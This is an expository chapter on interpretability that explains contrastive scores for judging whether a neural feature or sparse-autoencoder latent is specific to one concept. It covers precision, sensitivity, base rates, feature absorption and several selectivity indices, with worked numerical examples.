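# Contrastive objectives for measuring how specific a neural feature is to one concept

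## Features, concepts and the idea of a contrastive score

A contrastive objective is a score for a single feature in a neural network. It rises when the feature responds to inputs with a chosen property, such as being written in Arabic script, and falls when the feature responds to inputs without it. Researchers use such scores to check whether they have labeled a feature accurately, and to find the feature that best matches a concept among thousands of candidates. If the score is differentiable, which requires a smooth gate instead of a hard cutoff, they can also adjust a feature by gradient descent to raise its score.

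### Activations, neurons and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers a layer outputs for an input $x$ are the activations of $x$ at that layer. They form a vector $h(x)$ with $d$ entries, where $d$ is the width of the layer.

A neuron is one entry of this vector, at least where single entries have a role of their own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for layers with a "privileged basis", where something in the architecture sets the coordinate axes apart from other directions. This is usually a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which acts on each entry separately and replaces negative numbers with zero. Other parts of a network have no such axes. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream.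 One could rotate the coordinates of that sum and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing what the model computes, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

What one can always study is a direction: a vector $v$ in the same space as the activations. Projecting an activation onto it gives one number,

$$v \cdot h(x) = v_1 h_1(x) + \dots + v_d h_d(x),$$

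which is large when the activation points the same way as $v$. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ has a single 1 and is zero elsewhere. That many concepts correspond to directions is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A contrastive score can do without the hypothesis. All it needs is one number per input.

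A unit is any single scalar response inside a network, such as a neuron. A feature is any unit or direction whose scalar response someone is scoring. Much of the literature uses the word more strictly. Barez and colleagues, for instance, require a feature's activation to predict a concept and to have a causal bearing on it. The weaker sense is convenient for scoring because a candidate that matches nothing should still be able to receive a (low) score. A concept is a property that each input either has or lacks, according to labels or a labelling rule. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that no human could describe, but people cannot sort examples by a property they cannot recognise, so the definition here is narrower. The examples that have the concept are the positives, and those that lack it are the negatives.

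### Why one neuron responds to several things

Specificity is worth measuring because many neurons respond to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a well-known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a unit or direction that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

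The most discussed explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading along one also picks up a little of what lies along the others, which is called interference. If the properties are rare, they seldom occur together, and a ReLU can remove most of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case in which two properties share one dimension, where the presence of one adds 1 and the presence of the other subtracts 1. Applying a ReLU to the number and to its negative reads both properties back correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and neither is detected. If each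 occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data learn such arrangements. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two properties are represented by perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both properties even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common properties, each of which determines the next word. If the neuron fires for only one property, the network predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln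 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. These causes affect where one should look for features with good contrastive scores, but not how the score is computed, since it depends on a feature's responses and not on what causes them.

### Sparse autoencoders

When a network's concepts do not correspond to individual neurons, researchers have to find the directions in its activation space that represent them. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a smaller network trained on the original network's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

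The encoder is the half that decides which directions to use. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

where the matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent. It is zero on most inputs, and when it is above zero the latent fires. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the dictionary direction that belongs to latent $i$. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

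$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The L1 penalty pushes latents towards zero, with a strength set by $\beta$. It is used in place of the number of latents that fire, which would be more natural to penalise but is flat almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no signal. The autoencoder could shrink the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each $d_i$ at one.

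Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. One latent they highlight responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent barely fires to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The latent misses some Arabic, including the prefix "al-", which a different latent responds to. The researchers say they chose this example because it was easy to analyse, since a program can label Arabic script by its known blocks of character codes.

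The autoencoder's loss includes no labels or concepts. Sparsity may well encourage monosemantic latents, but we still have to check after training whether a particular latent is specific to a particular concept.

### What a list of strongest inputs leaves out

The usual way to find out what a feature responds to is to run a large collection of text or images through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly the feature responds, and read the top of the list. A hypothetical example shows the problem with this method. A collection has 100,000 sentences, 1,000 of them about chess, and two features respond most strongly to the same twenty chess sentences.

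| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Chess sentences on which it fires (of 1,000) | 1,000 | 400 |
| Average response when it fires on chess | 5 | 5 |
| Other sentences on which it fires (of 99,000) | 0 | 1,600 |
| Average response when it fires on those | none | 1 |
| Twenty strongest inputs | all chess | all chess |

Feature A is an ideal chess detector. Feature B does not fire on most chess sentences, and four fifths of its firings are on other topics, perhaps battles and lawsuits. A reader of the two lists would label both features "chess", because the lists show only the strongest responses and leave out the weaker ones, as well as the chess sentences on which B does not fire.

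Real features show both gaps. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model fifteen texts on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also made the latent fire. Of 1,347 latents with near-perfect scores on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The sample left out latents that fire rarely, so these figures may not hold for autoencoders as a whole. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to trigger a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for further real examples.

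*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for describing the neurons of vision networks in words, reports that its descriptions fit the 0.1% of images that activate a neuron most strongly, but that the weaker responses in the top 1% and 5% begin to include quite different things. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) criticises neuron labelling more generally, arguing that researchers mostly establish what activates a neuron and neglect its responses to everything else.

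The list of strongest inputs also depends on the collection it comes from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at one neuron of BERT, an early language model from Google. Its strongest inputs were questions about the meaning of songs in a collection from the website Quora, sentences that open with a date in Wikipedia, and sentences about people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of pockets and cases in a collection of novels. The control experiment is a greater concern for readers of such lists. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and for 27 of 33 directions chosen at random, but in only 4 of 29 sets of ten random sentences. The numbers are small and the model is old, but if random directions produce a clear pattern about as often as neurons do, such a pattern is weak evidence that a feature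 represents any concept.

### The general form of a contrastive objective

The remedy is to fix the concept in advance, collect positives and negatives, and look at the feature's response to all of them. Write $f(x)$ for that response, $P$ for the positives and $N$ for the negatives. A contrastive objective then has the general form

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} g\big(f(x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\, \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} g\big(f(x)\big),$$

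a reward for responses to positives minus a weighted penalty for responses to negatives. The function $g$ settles what counts as a response. It can leave $f(x)$ as it is, turn it into a yes or no at some cutoff, or do something smoother in between. The weight $\lambda$ settles how much a response to a negative costs.

The choice of $\lambda$ can change a feature's score substantially. In the chess example, with the plain response for $g$, Feature A scores 5 whatever $\lambda$ is, because it never fires on a negative. Feature B averages 2 over the positives and about 0.016 over the negatives, so with $\lambda = 1$ it scores about 1.98. It falls short of A's score almost entirely because of the chess sentences it misses. Its 1,600 misplaced firings outnumber the correct ones four to one, but they barely lower the score because they are averaged over 99,000 negatives. With $\lambda = 100$ the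 score drops to about 0.38. Neither value is right in general. A heavy penalty is needed when a feature has to flag a rare kind of text, but not when it only has to tell two equally common classes apart.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, uses a contrastive score from Cywiński and Deja. The score divides a latent's average activation on inputs with the concept by the sum of all latents' averages on those inputs, then subtracts the same ratio for inputs without the concept. The paper uses the latents with the highest scores to represent the concept.

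*CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, departs further from the formula. It runs two stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways through the model, averages each latent's activation over each story, and takes the largest absolute difference between a latent's two averages as the "contrastive score" for the whole autoencoder. Because the difference is absolute, neither story is treated as the positive example. A latent that separates the two stories may also respond to many things that appear in neither, so the score is at best indirect evidence of specificity to one concept.

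A contrastive score can also use the ratio of the two averages instead of their difference, or count how often a positive example outranks a negative one.

### Two senses of "contrastive"

In machine learning the word more often refers to something else. Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, review a family of training methods, with roots in the 1990s, that learn by comparing inputs in pairs. In a typical case a positive pair is two altered copies of one photograph, cropped or recoloured differently, and a negative pair comes from two different photographs. A network turns each image into a vector, its embedding, and training pulls the embeddings of a positive pair together and pushes those of a negative pair apart. For an embedding $z$ whose partner is $z'$, a common loss is

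$$-\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z' / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z \cdot z'_j / \tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the partner and a number of embeddings from other images. The loss is small when $z$ is much closer to its partner than to the rest.

A contrastive score for a feature compares one scalar response across two sets of inputs. It doesn't use pairs or distances between embeddings, and "positive" describes a single input that has the concept. The network can also stay unchanged, whereas contrastive representation learning trains one. The shared vocabulary can cause confusion, especially because "temperature" refers both to $\tau$ and to the number that sets how gradual a smooth gate is. In the loss above, $\tau$ rescales similarities between embeddings and is unrelated to any cutoff on a feature's response.

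### A family without a name

Scores that compare a feature's responses to positives with its responses to negatives have no agreed name, and researchers have arrived at them in several ways. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tabulates the measures that earlier studies of vision and language models used to check whether a neuron matches a concept, including recall, precision, the F1-score that combines them, the overlap between image regions, the area under a ranking curve and several kinds of correlation. Some of these measure only one side of the contrast, and the studies variously score whole inputs, single tokens or single pixels, so their results are hard to compare. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for browsing neurons, instead uses two measures from information theory, which it calls saliency and selectivity. It traces the underlying idea to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience,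 a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person or thing.

The same subtraction can also be used in reverse, to find the concept for a given neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses contrasting inputs to choose a text label for a neuron. One of its baselines scores each label by its similarity to the neuron's own examples minus its similarity to the contrasting ones. This baseline did consistently worse than the paper's own method of combining the two kinds of evidence, so plain subtraction is not necessarily the best contrast, at least for labelling.

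Part of the reason for the disorder may be that researchers have not settled what to measure. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, call a neuron monosemantic if only inputs that share one specific concept activate it, and they assume a list of concepts that divides all inputs into groups without overlap. Real text seldom divides that way, since one sentence can be about chess, written in French and phrased as a question. They also say it is unclear whether monosemanticity has a ground truth or an objective that could be optimised.

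## What it means for a feature to be specific to one concept

A feature is specific to a concept if it responds to inputs that have the concept and to no others. Measuring how far a real feature falls short of this requires a cutoff above which the feature counts as firing. Each input then belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether it has the concept and whether the feature fires.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
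|---|---|---|
| Input has the concept | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Input lacks the concept | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The counts in the cells give three ratios:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Sensitivity, which machine learning papers usually call recall, is the share of positives on which the feature fires. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives on which it fires, and precision is the share of its firings that fall on positives. In statistics, "specificity" means one minus the false-positive rate, but Bricken and colleagues use the word for precision. The two can differ greatly when the concept is rare.

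### Rare concepts

Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of 1,000 inputs, and a feature has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. In a million inputs, 1,000 contain the concept, and the feature fires on 900 of them. It also fires on 9,990 of the 999,000 inputs that don't contain the concept. Only 900 of its 10,890 firings are correct, so its precision is about 8%, although its specificity in the statistical sense is 99%.

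In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that have the concept (the base rate), $s$ the sensitivity and $q$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\,q}.$$

On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same feature has a precision of 0.9/0.91, or about 99%. So a precision figure means little unless the reader knows what proportion of the inputs were positives. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate, the feature's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

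### Firing on the concept and firing only on the concept

Firing on every instance of a concept and firing only on that concept are separate requirements, but definitions sometimes conflate them. A feature that fires on every input has perfect sensitivity for chess, and one that fires only on a single chess sentence has perfect precision, but neither is much use as a chess detector. Like Yan and colleagues, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, call a neuron monosemantic if it is active only on inputs that share one specific property, which allows it to miss some of those inputs. Their formula also requires the neuron to be active on all of them. The wording seems closer to ordinary usage, since a neuron that fires on half of all French text and on nothing else still reliably indicates French when it fires. Both versions depend on a definition of "active", and Wang,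 Di and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on one.

A contrastive objective has to weigh the two demands against each other. If its response function $g$ outputs only yes or no, the general form becomes $S = s - \lambda q$. The table compares the feature above, now called C, with a feature D that activates less readily, again for a concept that occurs in 1 of 1,000 inputs.

| | Feature C | Feature D |
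|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| False-positive rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 8% | 75% |
| Score with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Score with $\lambda = 999$ | −9.09 | 0.20 |

The value 999 is the number of negatives per positive, $(1-\pi)/\pi$. With this weight the score equals $(TP - FP)$ divided by the number of positives, so each false positive cancels one true positive. If one false positive should cancel $c$ true positives, the right weight is $c(1-\pi)/\pi$.

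The trade-off also appears in real autoencoders. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that mark the first letter of a token in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in autoencoders where few latents fire per token, and the reverse where many fire. No autoencoder in the collection matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on the same activations.

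### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues tried to establish both properties for their latent for Arabic script. The ratio of the latent's sensitivity $s$ to its false-positive rate $q$ can be calculated from its precision of 81% and the base rate of 0.13%. The odds that a token is Arabic are 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, when the latent fires, and about 0.0013 for a random token. Dividing the first by the second gives $s/q$, which is about 3,300. The latent is therefore about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on any other, and since $s$ cannot exceed 1, its false-positive rate is at most about 0.03%. Because Arabic tokens are so rare, a latent must be very selective to reach 81% precision.

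The evidence on sensitivity is weaker. Bricken and colleagues give no percentage, only a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activity and a computed Arabic score over 40 million tokens. Correlation mixes the two demands. For two rare yes-or-no variables it is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity, so a feature that misses many positives can score the same as one that fires on many negatives. (The latent's activations are graded, so one cannot use the formula to work out its sensitivity exactly.)

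Some of the misses also depend on what counts as a positive. The model's tokeniser often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the last, while another latent fires on the first. Counting half a character as Arabic therefore lowers the latent's measured sensitivity. The labels can distort precision too. Bricken and colleagues note that their labelling program for a second latent, which responds to DNA sequences, fails to label sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases. The latent's correct firings on these sequences then count as false positives.

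*Towards Monosemanticity* focuses more on precision than on recall, on the grounds that precision matters more for ruling out polysemanticity. That seems right, since a neuron that responds to both Korean and HTTP requests fires on text that isn't Korean, which lowers its precision as a Korean detector. But a latent that fires only on Arabic may still miss some of the Arabic in a text.

### Selectivity, monosemanticity and causal effect

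Several other quantities have similar names. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) defines a neuron's selectivity for a concept as its saliency for that concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for every concept in the set. Saliency measures how unusually strong the neuron's statistical link to a concept is among all neurons. Knauer and Rodner studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, on records of emergency patients, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. The highest selectivity they found was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital malformations, and they conclude that they found no neuron that responds almost exclusively to one concept.

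A share depends on what else is in the set, and Knauer and Rodner warn that smaller sets tend to give higher values. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for one code and 0.02 for each of the others. Its selectivity is 0.39 in a set of 24 codes and 0.04 in a set of 354, even though its responses are the same. *ConceptTracer* computes the same kind of share from a different saliency and shows this effect in practice, with lower selectivity for its 354 narrow and 282 intermediate codes than for its 24 broad ones. A share also doesn't measure error rates, so a neuron with a very weak link to one code and none to the rest still gets the maximum selectivity of 1.

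Monosemanticity need not involve a named concept. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used artificial data where every property is known, and divided a neuron's strongest response to any property by the sum of its responses to all of them. A neuron that responds only to Hebrew gets a perfect score on such a measure but is not specific to Arabic. Other scores need no labels, such as the one Wang and colleagues base on how far a response lies from the neuron's average.

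*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The probe is trained once on the real task, such as naming a word's part of speech, and again on the control task, in which each word has a fixed but random label. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task has a selectivity of 25 points, and much of its success may come from memorising words. Knauer and Rodner cite this work for their own measure, but the two measures have little in common beyond the name.

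Finally, a feature can be specific in its effects on the network's output. When Wang and colleagues switched off a neuron for French in several language models, the models' predictions got worse mainly on French text. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent from a short passage, predictions got worse for every token in Arabic script and better for a full stop. Error rates describe only when a feature fires, so they don't measure what would happen without it.

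### Subsets, unions and correlated concepts

A feature for part of a concept has high precision but low sensitivity for the whole concept. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Each latent misses the other's tokens when scored for "starts with L", but may be nearly perfect when scored for its own narrower concept. This is called feature splitting, and Chanin and colleagues do not consider it a serious problem, because a reader can easily see what each latent does.

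High precision alone does not determine which concept a feature represents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) discusses latents for combinations such as "red triangle". Such a latent has perfect precision for both "red" and "triangle", and only its low sensitivity to each concept shows that it is not a feature for either one.

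The pattern reverses for a feature that fires on a union of two concepts. A feature that fires on all chess and all battles has full sensitivity for chess, and its precision is the share of its firings that are on chess. If the negatives contain no battles, the feature looks perfect. Whether a union counts as one concept or two depends partly on vocabulary. We treat "capital or lowercase L" as a single letter, but the faces of cats and the fronts of cars are a standard example of polysemanticity, presumably because we have no use for a word that covers both. Whether a feature is judged monosemantic therefore depends on the list of concepts, and Wang and colleagues note that the lists in earlier studies ranged from about a hundred entries to a hundred thousand.

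Correlated concepts are harder to tell apart. If most photographs of planes show the sky, a sky detector has high sensitivity for planes, and if the negatives are all indoor scenes, it also has a low false-positive rate. Only photographs of planes on the ground or skies without planes would show that it detects sky rather than planes.

Autoencoders can also mix correlated concepts in a single latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with one latent on artificial data with two properties. The second property occurred only with the first, in a fifth of the cases where the first was present. The latent's direction took on a component of the second property about a quarter as large as its component of the first, because capturing both properties imperfectly gives a lower squared reconstruction error than capturing one exactly. This mixing changes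 neither error rate, since the second property never occurs without the first; the latent just responds more strongly when both are present. If the second property can also occur alone, the latent may fire on it, producing false positives.

### Different meanings at different strengths

What a feature responds to can change with the strength of its response. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the non-zero activations of units in an image classifier into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "and not", that best matched the image regions where the unit's activation fell in that range. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another matched streets in every range, but in increasingly specific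 settings as the activation rose.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random units by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic across the full range of activation. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues call such judgements subjective, and part of the gap may come from the weakest activations, which often don't correspond to any particular concept. In the lowest range, 93% of units got labels such as "black or blue or grey", and units in untrained networks get similar labels. Still, a claim that a feature is specific should state the activation level at which it holds. The Arabic latent is a mild example, since its precision is far lower when it fires weakly.

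### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders have a failure of their own called feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate on some examples of that concept because a narrower latent activates on them instead. Chanin and colleagues, who named it, trace it to the sparsity penalty.

The token "short" has two properties: it starts with S, and it is the word "short". Suppose the network represents these properties by perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$, so that the activation for "short" is $p + c$. An autoencoder with a latent for each property fires both at strength 1, for an L1 penalty proportional to 2. It could instead replace the latent for "short" with one whose direction is $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. Firing that latent alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the same activation and reduces the 2 to about 1.41. The latent for "starts with S" must then stay off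 for "short", which happens if its encoder computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot h - c \cdot h)$. The result is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". Training therefore favors a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short". The penalty can be reduced this way only because "short" always starts with S. On artificial data with four independent properties, Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder learned one clean latent for each. When they changed the data so that one property occurred only together with another, the more general latent stopped firing on inputs that had both.

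The hole is in the encoder, since the general latent's dictionary direction still matched its property in the artificial data, and projecting "short" onto $p$ in the example gives a full response of 1. Scoring a latent and scoring its dictionary direction may therefore give different sensitivities for what looks like the same feature.

In an autoencoder trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent appears to mark tokens that start with S, but it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe for S as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed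 the S component from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the information about the first letter had moved into the narrower latent and was not missing.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure counts a case only if none of the main latents activate and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer, so it probably underestimates the problem. It also relies on switching latents off, which stops working after layer 17 because the spelling information has by then moved to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, instead measures how much of the probe's direction other latents supply when the main ones supply too little of it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic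 Interpretability* (2026) extends that test from first letters to families of concepts.

A contrastive score alone cannot detect absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on seven of ten tokens with a concept, while other latents cover the remaining three. Its sensitivity is 70% and its absorption score is 30%. If no other latent covered those three tokens, the sensitivity would be the same but the absorption score would be zero. Sensitivity also hardly drops if the latent misses only one word among thousands, even if it misses that word every time. That could matter a great deal to someone who relies on the latent to flag a dangerous kind of text.

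The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues. In a small model trained on children's stories, they had found that a latent for female words in a 300-latent autoencoder fired on the name "Lily", while its counterpart in a 1,000-latent autoencoder did not, because a separate latent for "Lily" had taken over. Their method trains several nested dictionaries at once and requires the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations on their own, so a general latent in a small dictionary cannot rely on a specialised latent outside it to represent "Lily". This reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B, with slightly worse reconstruction. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, and narrow autoencoders mix correlated concepts most, so *Feature Hedging* describes the method as reducing absorption while making this mixing worse.

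Some later work uses "absorption" in a different sense, where one latent for a family, such as "fruit", replaces the separate latents for its members, such as "apple". *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this replacement lowers the loss. Suppose $k$ members are present at once, and each is the sum of a shared direction and its own component of size $\alpha$. Each latent that fires adds $\beta$ to the loss. Separate latents reconstruct everything, for a loss of $\beta k$. One shared latent leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, for a loss of $\beta + \alpha^2 k$, which is lower when $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. Autoencoders trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Scored for "apple", the remaining fruit latent has full sensitivity but low precision, unlike the latent that skips "short", which loses sensitivity but stays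 precise.

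## Scores from average responses, cutoffs and rankings

There are many ways to turn a feature's responses to positives and negatives into one number, and they can give conflicting results even for simple features. The three toy features below are unrelated to the lettered features in earlier examples, and each has four positives and four negatives.

| | Responses to positives | Responses to negatives |
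|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature B | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Feature A responds weakly to every positive and to nothing else. Feature B responds very strongly to one positive and misses the other three. Feature C responds to every input, but more strongly to positives. A best fits the ordinary idea of a specific feature, although someone who only needs to tell positives from negatives could use C just as well.

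### Average responses

The simplest score is the mean gap, which is the average response to positives minus the average response to negatives. It is 2 for A and 3 for both B and C, so the most specific feature comes last. B ties with C because one response of 12 has the same effect on an average as four responses of 3. The mean gap also depends on scale, since doubling every response doubles the gap. This makes it a poor way to compare neurons that differ in typical response strength. It also means that anyone adjusting a direction to raise its mean gap can do so by making the vector longer. The base rate does not affect the mean gap, because each group has its own average.

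Dividing the gap by the spread of the responses removes the dependence on scale. If the spread is measured within the groups, as the square root of the average of their two variances, B scores 0.82. A and C have no score, because their responses don't vary within either group and the spread is zero. Real responses always vary a little, but a very small spread can still make the score very large. If one of A's four responses were 2.1 instead of 2, A would score about 66.

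Using the spread of all responses together avoids this. The result is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between response and label, up to a factor that depends on the base rate $\pi$:

$$r = \frac{(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages and $\sigma$ is the overall standard deviation. A and C both get the maximum of 1, and B gets 0.38. The price is that correlation changes with the base rate. Take a feature whose two groups have averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1 each. Its correlation is 0.71 if half of the inputs are positives and 0.06 if one in a thousand is. The low figure isn't unreasonable. If the responses follow bell curves around 0 and 2, about nine in ten responses above 3 come from negatives at that base rate.

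A third option is to divide the gap by the sum of the averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, took this idea from neuroscience, where similar indices describe how selectively a brain cell responds. Their class selectivity index uses a unit's average response to each class of image in a test set:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

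Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean across the other classes. If a chosen concept replaces the top class, A and B score 1 and C scores 3/7, or about 0.43. The index therefore penalises C for responding to negatives, but B still scores 1 despite missing three positives.

Rescaling a feature's responses doesn't change the index, but adding a constant to them does. For example, subtracting 2 from all of C's responses would raise its score to 1. The index also requires responses that are never negative. The ReLU units that Morcos and colleagues studied meet this requirement, but a projection onto a direction can be negative. Averages of 3 and −1 would give a score of 2, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.

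The more serious weakness, for anyone interested in monosemanticity, is that the index lumps all the other classes together. Suppose a unit responds equally to two classes and not at all to the rest. With ten classes it scores 0.8, and with a thousand it scores 0.998. A unit for cat faces and car fronts could therefore look almost perfectly selective. Morcos and colleagues mention a different limitation, which is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, a score that does count such information, and the two measures moved in opposite directions in one comparison. Batch normalisation, a common technique that standardises each unit's responses during training, lowered the class selectivity of units in small image classifiers and raised their mutual information with the class. Whether the technique makes units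 more or less informative about classes thus depends on the score. (The index has also served as a term in a training loss, in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020).)

### Cutoffs

With a cutoff, the score depends only on the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. One such score is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Two others are the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and intersection over union (IoU):

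$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

IoU is the number of inputs that both have the concept and make the feature fire, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. It ranks features in the same order as F1, since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

With a cutoff at 1, A is perfect by all three measures. C fires on all eight inputs, so it has an IoU of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, but its sensitivity minus false-positive rate is zero. With a cutoff at 3, C is perfect and A never fires, so A scores zero on all three. B has an IoU of 0.25 at both cutoffs, and it would have the same score if its one strong response were 4 instead of 12.

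IoU and F1 leave out true negatives, so they change with the concept's base rate. The feature in the earlier rare-concept example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Its IoU is 0.89 on a balanced test set but only 0.08 if the concept occurs in one in a thousand inputs. Its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate is 0.89 in both cases.

A fixed cutoff also makes the score depend on scale, as the toy features show. One remedy is to give each feature its own cutoff, set so that the feature fires on a chosen share of the inputs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image classifiers, where each unit produces a map of responses across the image. They set each unit's cutoff so that its responses exceeded it at 0.5% of all positions in a large image collection. They then enlarged the map to image size and compared the area above the cutoff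 with the areas labelled for each of 1,197 concepts, adding up the overlaps over the whole collection. A unit counted as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeded 0.04.

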